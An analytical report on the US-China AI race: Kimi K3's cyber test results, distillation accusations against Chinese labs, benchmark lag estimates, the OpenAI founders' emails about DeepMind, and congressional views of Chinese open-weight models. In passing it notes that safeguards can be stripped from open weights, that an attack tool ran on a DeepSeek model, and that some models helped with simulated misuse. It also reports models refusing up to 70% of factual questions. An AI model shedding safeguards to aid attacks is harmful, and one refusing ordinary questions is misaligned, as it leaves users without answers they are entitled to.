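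These results are good evidence that K3 was well behind in cyber capability, though the simulated network had no defenders and models faced no consequences for setting off alarms. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone with its weights can try to remove them. The gap in what a criminal could do with these models was therefore smaller than the tests measured.

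The size of the gap also depends on which American models K3 is compared with. In a CAISI test published two weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in that test and 24.4 in the later one, so the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, K3 seems to have been much closer to the American models released in the spring than to the best ones of July.

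### How did Moonshot come so close?

One explanation is efficiency. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that a small lab with good judgement can build a strong model with less compute, even if it can't afford to serve that model to many customers. Patel largely agreed, crediting Moonshot's talented team and its research on training methods, model design and data. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* likewise points to innovations that Chinese labs have published and American researchers have recognised.

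But American labs can read those papers too, and they have more chips for testing new ideas. Followers save compute mainly because someone else has already shown what works. In one example from Epoch AI, a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts such savings are large enough to close the gap.

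Another explanation is that Moonshot had more compute than people thought, perhaps because it rented chips abroad. According to the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies rent mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, and American rules allow this even for Nvidia's best chips. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. But the White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

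If that is true, K3 is weaker evidence of efficiency than it seemed. An observer can't judge a lab's efficiency without knowing how much compute it used, and the White House and Moonshot's admirers disagree about how much Moonshot used.

### How much is distillation worth?

The remaining explanation is distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated how much distillation helps Chinese labs. IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting chips that the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

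The sixteenfold American advantage in compute is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. Winning back 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is how 80,000 Hours describes the benefit.

The result depends heavily on the starting ratio. If the Americans had only 8 times as much compute, the expected lead would be 3 × 3.25 = 9.75 months, and distillation would have to close only about three months of that lead to produce the same lag. Heim's factory comparison also raises a problem for the method, because the quality of China's best model depends on how much compute one lab puts into it, and a lab can concentrate its chips on a single model while a richer rival spreads its own over many products.

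IFP based its figure for distillation on limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that distillation can work very well on a small model, but not how much a lab gains by using a rival's answers to train a model as large as K3.

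IFP's figures also imply that distillation accounts for nearly all of China's catching up. If compute puts China 13 months behind and distillation recovers 6.5 of them, the predicted lag is 6.5 months, almost exactly what analysts observe. But published research, cheaper second-hand training data and ideas picked up from former colleagues surely help a follower too. ChinaTalk agrees, and suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months. If so, either the true lag is shorter than the observed one or the 13-month starting figure is too low.

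In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) gives a reason to think distillation matters less. Beren says labs mostly use distilled data to give a model a good start, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that software can check, such as code that has to pass a test. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, and so knows the practice first-hand but has some interest in defending it.

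Both views could be partly right, because a model that is stronger before reinforcement learning needs less of it to reach a given level. The views differ on how much compute this saves, and only the labs have run the training that would settle the question.

### Accusations and denials

In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence that Chinese companies were systematically harvesting their models' outputs. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them, leaving about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls DeepSeek's use quite small and suggests that Anthropic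 listed the company first because Americans know its name.

Three million exchanges could still have been useful, given what DeepSeek achieved with 800,000 examples. Anthropic could also count only exchanges from accounts it had caught. By September, it was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Fable 5. The timing makes it unlikely that this explains much of K3's ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 and switched off everyone's access three days later, because the Trump administration had barred non-Americans from using it. But Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, or collected answers from older Claude models over a much longer period. Bakker thought K3's results "impossible to explain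 through distillation alone".

The Decoder suggested that K3's weak cyber scores support the accusation. Anthropic blocks requests for help with advanced cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about programming but little about hacking. K3's scores fit that pattern, but they would also be expected if the lab had put its limited compute into skills that customers pay for. K3 was also behind on FrontierMath, although a block on hacking requests would not stop a distiller from collecting answers to maths problems.

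Chinese officials have defended distillation more than they have denied it. According to a US official's account in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials called it a standard technique when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against genuine theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) argued that a White House memo on distillation was meant to keep access to advanced AI in line with American interests. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, but using fraudulent accounts to do it is harder to defend.

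Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, banned the company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites Chinese media reports that he thought copying Claude could help a lab keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. Zhang had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, so his remarks suggest that at least one well-informed Chinese executive thinks distillation works. He may also have wanted to avoid American sanctions.

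American labs have since tried to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Distillers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, so they may lose less in programming than in mathematics. If IFP is right about distillation and the defences keep working, the Chinese lag should grow by several months during 2027. If the lag stays the same, Beren's view will be more plausible.

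### The lags people stated in 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives one of the more careful estimates of the gap, combining scores from many tests into a single scale. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used its own tests and found the same four-month gap on short cyber tasks, but a gap of almost seven months on long simulated attacks.

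Other analysts worked from published scores. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared Chinese and American results on public and private tests before GLM-5.2 came out. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a comparison of open and closed models by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Mozilla campaigns for open models, though its estimates use other organisations' data. In late November, Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could widen the lag.

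| Source | Date in 2026 | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times (Tveit Ihle) | June | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Hindustan Times (Tveit Ihle) | June | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| The Next Web (Bloomberg Intelligence) | June | Leading benchmark scores | 6% |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 months |
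| scaling01 | July | K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July | K3, estimated score on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla) | September | Artificial Analysis index | 3 points |
| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla) | September | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Hindustan Times | October | Researchers' general estimate | 3–6 months |
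| Ahmed | November | Possible future lag | Up to 9 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from what each analyst measured. In CAISI's scores, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3 on three sets of school maths problems, and Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model announced in April, averaged 97.4. On two cyber tests, GLM-5.2 averaged about 30 and Mythos Preview about 61. An index made mostly of easy tests would therefore show China level with the United States, while one made mostly of hard cyber tests would show it far behind.

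A gap of 3 points or 6% is difficult to interpret because, once most models score above 95% on a test, even a large difference in ability changes the score very little. Epoch AI's index corrects for this by estimating how difficult each test is, and K3's lag on it is about three times as long as on the Artificial Analysis index. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to work with software tools and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths.

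Private tests usually show a longer lag than public ones. Zhipu described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese labs train their models towards the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

Analysts also date models by their public release, which leaves out the time a lab keeps a model to itself. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk argues that American labs hold their best models back for longer than Chinese labs do, and adds two months to the American lead, though that figure is a personal estimate. UK AISI's tests may instead overstate the lead, because its staff did not try to get the best performance out of the open models.

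Most of these figures measure how long ago American models reached the best Chinese model's current score. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare needs a forecast of when Chinese models will reach today's American level. scaling01's backward-looking estimate of K3's lag was 4.4–5.3 months. The same analyst expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview's overall ability about 8.6 months after that model's announcement, and Zhipu to take slightly longer. These forecasts only extend past trends, so they are much less certain.

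A lead of a given number of months also matters more when AI improves faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model six months ahead can handle tasks 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times as long. If it doubled only once a year, the same lead would mean tasks 2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4 times as long. The lag can therefore stay at six months while the difference in what the two countries' models can do grows.

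The estimates that deserve the most weight use many tests of varied difficulty and put the overall lag at around five to seven months. K3 is well within the range that Epoch AI had recorded since 2023. Anyone who had followed these measurements should have expected a Chinese model about as good as K3 in the summer of 2026, and K3 mostly surprised people who had relied on chip counts.

### Do the measurements change anyone's mind?

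Qian argues that Americans keep believing China is about to catch up, whatever the measurements show. Amodei had written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. When benchmarks show China behind, people point to another supposed advantage, such as how widely its models are used. Qian thinks many Americans are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek.

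Some of the coverage of K3 supports this. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) said that China had gone, seemingly very suddenly, from up to five years behind to just a few months. The largest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 is 14 months. DW made China's progress look far more dramatic by starting from a lag that the measurements do not show.

Qian is right that Chinese models have stayed months behind, but the belief that China is gaining ground comes from evidence as well as anxiety. UK AISI's measurements show that open models' lag in cybersecurity has shrunk, from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025 to 4–7 months for recent ones.

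In a joint report in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made a stronger claim, that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind, particularly in cybersecurity. They cited an unnamed American developer, which had reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release.

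A five-month lag is within the range UK AISI had already published, so the claim does not show that China suddenly sped up. The claim also covers only one skill and comes from a company that competes with Zhipu. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, confirmed only that Zhipu's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and it could still be weaker than Mythos Preview.

If the developer was right, the result is still important. UK AISI had warned that its July estimate could not predict whether open models would soon repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. scaling01 forecast that Zhipu would not match Mythos Preview's overall ability until about the end of December. Matching it at building cyberattacks by September would mean that a dangerous skill had spread more than three months before general ability was expected to.

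The committees and Qian are also answering different questions. Qian wants to know whether China is about to overtake the United States, and the measurements indicate that it isn't. The committees are worried about what attackers can download, and a model can be dangerous while trailing the leaders by half a year. They cite breaches in September and October at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro had done worse than GLM-5.2, which was about seven months behind.

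## How do rival developers judge a new lab?

Rival developers understand the technology better than most governments do, and some have worked with the people they are judging. They usually keep their judgements private, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of them public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages between OpenAI's founders, mostly from 2015 to 2019.

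### What OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and OpenAI launched that December.

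OpenAI's founders believed that DeepMind was ahead, and they were right. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 graphics chips, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had come from Google, estimated that Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, had about 100,000.

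They also believed that DeepMind's success would give one person control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In February 2016 Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". The released messages contain no explanation of what Hassabis had said or done to justify this worry.

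Some of Musk's distrust came from Larry Page, a Google co-founder and once his friend. Musk testified that Page had called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Yarhi-Milo found that leaders give great weight to vivid personal impressions like this one. But the remark was evidence about Page's views, not Hassabis's.

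Hassabis did have a plan that could alarm outsiders. He hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*. People compared this plan, too, to the Manhattan Project. Hassabis was angry when OpenAI launched, because Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans at a safety meeting. Hassabis and Altman both wanted to concentrate talent in one project, and each had reason to distrust one run by someone else.

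Wanting a single team is very different from wanting a dictatorship. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, told The Decoder (2024) that most of what the emails said about DeepMind was "absolute rubbish" and that its staff were simply scientists. He was defending his former lab, and Mallaby's book also relies on DeepMind's account. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* mentions more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis.

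DeepMind's conduct is better evidence. Its leaders spent years trying to win more independence from Google and failed, and in 2021 they gave away the code of AlphaFold 2. Neither fits a lab that wants to rule the world, though such a lab could still give away a biology tool. The founders also seem to have exaggerated how much depended on Hassabis. Google has since reorganised DeepMind and made him its chairman instead of its head, according to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*.

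### How those beliefs shaped OpenAI

Fear of Google influenced OpenAI's structure, finances and public image. The founders chose a non-profit so that no company would own the technology. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group looking to collaborate widely, although Altman's first email had been about building the technology before Google did.

A rival who believed OpenAI's launch announcement of $1 billion in funding would have overestimated its money about sevenfold. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote in an email that they should announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, and said that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

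Outsiders could also have misread OpenAI's name and its early habit of publishing research. In January 2016 Sutskever told his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever called it "totally OK to not share the science", and defended sharing in the short term partly because it helped recruitment.

DeepMind took OpenAI seriously. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk testified that Page, his Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Hassabis did everything they could to keep Sutskever, and that Page stopped speaking to Musk after they failed. These efforts show that Google respected OpenAI's researchers, but they don't show what it thought of OpenAI's aims.

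By 2017 the founders had begun to fear one another for the same reason they feared Hassabis. They were planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that he could end up with absolute control of AGI, and that it made no sense to escape one possible dictator by creating another. In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They had worked with Altman for nearly two years, with access that no government or competitor would get, and still could not tell what he wanted.

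### Musk's forecast

On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83. Karpathy called the count an imperfect measure, but within an hour Musk had told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, so the count was a poor measure of its ability.

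Musk left the board the next month. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that Musk told staff he was unhappy with their progress in overtaking DeepMind, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That February, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, urged him to find a way to "slow Demis down". Musk doubted he could. In December he put the chance of OpenAI becoming relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

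Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google was trying to catch up. But Musk had made an exception for a dramatic change, and there was one. In March 2019 Altman told him that OpenAI had created a company that could take outside investment, and that it was discussing a multi-billion-dollar deal. Musk was right that OpenAI needed billions, but wrong to think it had almost no chance of getting them without him. His pessimism also suited his proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

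Musk followed a rule that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". American analysts of Soviet missiles reasoned similarly. A high estimate of a rival may only make a company work harder, but Musk's high estimate of Google helped lead him to give up on OpenAI.

### What the trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had betrayed its charitable mission. That December, OpenAI (2024) published more of the founders' messages to argue that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). An antitrust question remained open. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

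Because the outcome of the case depended on a deadline, the court did not decide whose account of the founders' motives was true. The written record is also incomplete. Lawyers blacked out many passages, and when Zilis brought up slowing Hassabis down, Musk replied that it was best to talk by phone.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

In 2022 Google was the established leader judging a smaller newcomer, OpenAI. In 2017 its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, and in 2021 it had announced a conversational model called LaMDA. In June 2022 one of Google's engineers, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Google should have learned from this how strongly people could respond to a chatbot. But when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November, Google had still let only limited groups of outsiders try LaMDA.

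Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They must already have known about the technology, because OpenAI had been selling developers access to similar models. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to be more cautious than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. OpenAI had less reputation to lose and no search business to protect. The dilemma in the title of Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* is that a successful company hesitates to sell a new product that threatens its old one. A chatbot threatens Google's search business because it answers questions directly, which leaves fewer search results to put advertisements beside.

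Google therefore mainly misjudged public demand. OpenAI misjudged it too. It had released ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and the response surprised its own staff. OpenAI's willingness to release should have been easier to predict, because it had been selling access to its models since 2020.

Google probably also underestimated OpenAI's capability, though the evidence for this is GPT-4, not ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, so a rival who tested ChatGPT in December was testing OpenAI's second-best model. Few documents show what Google's leaders thought of OpenAI before ChatGPT, so these conclusions rest mostly on what Google did. Google later recovered, and Fortune credited Hassabis with making OpenAI declare its own "code red".

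### Anthropic and OpenAI since the split

OpenAI's founders started it because they distrusted an older lab, and some of their own staff soon did the same. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said his group had its own view of how to build AI safely, and that acting on it was more productive than continuing to argue with someone else's view. He denied leaving over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

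Jan Leike, who had helped lead an OpenAI safety team, resigned in May 2024 and said that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. He had seen OpenAI's decisions from the inside, so his complaint deserves more weight than the usual criticism from a competitor, though he had just lost an internal argument.

Altman has questioned Anthropic's motives too. In February 2026, Anthropic ran television commercials that mocked the idea of ads in chatbots. Altman called the commercials dishonest and accused the company of wanting to control what people do with AI. OpenAI's founders had accused DeepMind of much the same thing a decade earlier.

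The two companies learned more by testing each other's models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. These findings are specific, and Anthropic's partly favored its rival. But they concern how models behave, and a well-behaved model does not prove that its developer has good motives.

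OpenAI may one day have to judge those motives formally. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and it would give up its own chance to be first if it decided that one did.

### What rivals know better than governments

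Developers can judge a rival's technique by trying to reproduce it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella in a 2019 email that he had dismissed the game-playing systems of OpenAI and DeepMind as stunts. He changed his mind when the labs used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy, and he concluded that Microsoft was years behind. An official who read the labs' papers might have known that the models were impressive but not how hard they were to build.

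Staff who change employers bring knowledge with them. In his estimate of Google's chips, Sutskever noted that Google Brain's experiments sometimes used up DeepMind's share, a detail he could hardly have learned from a published paper. Labs worry about losing such people. In 2023 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella that it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon".

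Staff moves between labs also lead to accusations. Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over an engineer, Xuechen Li, whom xAI accused of stealing trade secrets. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal them.

Developers also use each other's models every day and notice strengths and weaknesses that a fixed set of questions may miss. For example, Dean Ball's impression of Kimi K3 after long coding sessions was close to later estimates based on test scores. A developer can see how rivals use its services too, which is how Anthropic counted the fraudulent accounts it linked to Chinese labs.

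This expertise helps developers judge a rival's present abilities more than its future ones. In the email with his chip estimates, Sutskever also wrongly predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would solve the problem of adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) by the end of the next month.

### Why public statements need discounting

A feared rival is useful to developers that want something from a government. A developer that opposes new safety rules can argue that the rules would let China take the lead, one that wants export controls can describe Chinese labs as close behind, and one that wants public money can present its project as part of a national race. The same developer has reason to belittle its competitors to customers, investors or possible recruits.

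At Musk's trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit an attempt "to sabotage a competitor" and told the jury that Musk might have the Midas touch in some areas, "but not in AI", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

Rendall and colleagues observe that Americans have widely accepted the story of a race with China. They cite *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors discuss technology actors as "power brokers" in the US–China "AI race". They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 that "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" are important. His company, Meta, would benefit from both faster American innovation and slower rivals.

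Executives may sincerely believe in the threat they describe. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's AI plans and warned them that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He was writing privately, so he probably meant it. But a sincere fear can also be convenient. Musk added that this might be another reason to "change course", and Brockman replied with a plan to create a for-profit company and later a government project.

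Statements from people with a stake in the outcome can also be accurate. Amodei was a competitor arguing for export controls when he estimated how far DeepSeek lagged, and his estimate has held up well. It makes sense to give such statements less weight without ignoring them.

As an example with invented figures, suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese lab is close to the frontier. An American developer that wants export controls would say so 90% of the time if it were true, and 70% of the time if it were false. Hearing the developer say that the lab is close should raise the official's estimate only slightly:

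P(close | developer says so) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

If the developer instead said that the lab was far behind, the chance that this was true would rise from 50% to 75% (0.15 / 0.20), because the developer would rarely say so if it were false.

Officials can also ask for the evidence behind a claim. The American developer that told Congress about Zhipu's progress in cyberattacks had an interest in what Congress concluded, but it was describing an open-weight model, so government testers could repeat its experiments. They have no similar way to check a developer's claim about what Zhipu's leaders intend.

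## How do governments read a lab's goals and loyalties?

Unlike most rival developers, governments worry about what a foreign lab would do for its own state, such as hand over customers' data or adapt a model for the army. Officials cannot observe this in advance, so they infer it from who owns and funds the lab, which contracts it has signed and what the law can force it to do.

### From ownership to loyalty

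A contract with an army shows that a lab has agreed to at least one military job, while a law shows what a state could demand even from a reluctant lab. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In the United States, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results, according to The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

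A company's ownership is a poor guide to whether it works for the military. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 338 suppliers of AI to China's armed forces and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. An analyst who looked only at firms that declare state owners would miss about 250 of these suppliers.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, explains why a government may suspect a whole foreign industry. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Kot calls the ease of telling these apart "distinguishability", and argues that it depends on the country as well as the technology. A state can more easily divert private firms' work to the military if those firms have to serve its aims. A civilian invention is also more likely to end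 up in a weapon if the civilian and military industries are closely connected. When both conditions hold, a harmless product does little to reassure outsiders, and the security dilemma gets worse.

Kot uses this idea to explain American export controls. From the 1990s, American officials approved sales to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly help its military. As they found it harder to tell civilian buyers from military ones, they moved towards restricting the whole country, including through the October 2022 limits on advanced chips. Officials considered the policy defensive and insisted that they were targeting China's military, not its economy, but some analysts saw a hostile attempt to stop China from becoming an economic equal. Kot cautions that the theory rests on a single case and may draw too sharp a contrast between American markets and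 Chinese state capitalism.

### How Congress read DeepSeek

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek that called the company's ties to Chinese government interests "significant". According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee used corporate filings to argue that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled it together with the hedge fund High-Flyer. The committee connected both firms to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. It also objected that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China. CyberScoop quotes the committee's conclusion that DeepSeek "can function as an open-source intelligence asset".

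The phrase "can function as" describes an opportunity, and the committee had good evidence for it. If the data is in China, Chinese officials can demand it, whatever Liang wants. The links to distributors are weaker evidence of loyalty, because a purely commercial lab in China would also need to buy servers. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work itself, which suggests that DeepSeek did not begin as a state project.

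The committee also found it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, and cited reports that the company had tens of thousands of restricted chips, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage*. If this is true, DeepSeek was willing to break American rules, but a start-up desperate to catch up might do the same without instruction from Beijing.

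### Is open release a state strategy?

In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee concluded that Chinese labs give away their models' weights as part of a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

The committees cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with products that would be hard for users to give up. Leading Chinese labs are losing a lot of money, and state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help sustain them. Some of their newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which the committees interpret as China starting to collect its reward.

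The chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

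Some Chinese writers do recommend such a strategy. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng urges China to secure markets in "intermediate countries" at the lowest possible cost, and to accept losses if necessary. Di is a professor at Renmin University who often talks to government officials, so his views may have some influence. *China's AI Gambit* (Liu, 2025) presents open-source technology and technical standards as a way for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

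But a recommendation does not prove that a policy exists. The timing also suggests that government thinking partly followed the companies. *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) opens with the success of open models such as DeepSeek's. It appeared in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin that March, three months after DeepSeek released V3's weights. The state may have adopted a strategy that the labs had already chosen for their own reasons.

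The committees seem to have been confident of their conclusion from the start. In a letter to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, the lawmakers wrote that Beijing had been "explicit" that spreading open-weight AI served its interests. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* quoted the letter when the inquiry opened. The lawmakers may have been right, but evidence that a government benefits from something does not show that the government caused it.

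Much of the inquiry's new evidence came from American customers. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the committees' figure that 60% of American requests through the service OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This evidence explains why Americans use the models, but customers have no way to know why a lab released them. Uren also called the report "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks.

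### Other explanations for open release

Smaller labs have a commercial reason to publish their weights. Open release brings them prestige and worldwide attention, though it does not cover the huge cost of training and running models, as Taipei Times (2026) pointed out in an article about Alibaba's shift away from openness. We would expect the new licences from any company that gives a product away to win users and later starts charging, so they fit the commercial explanation as well as they fit the committees' theory.

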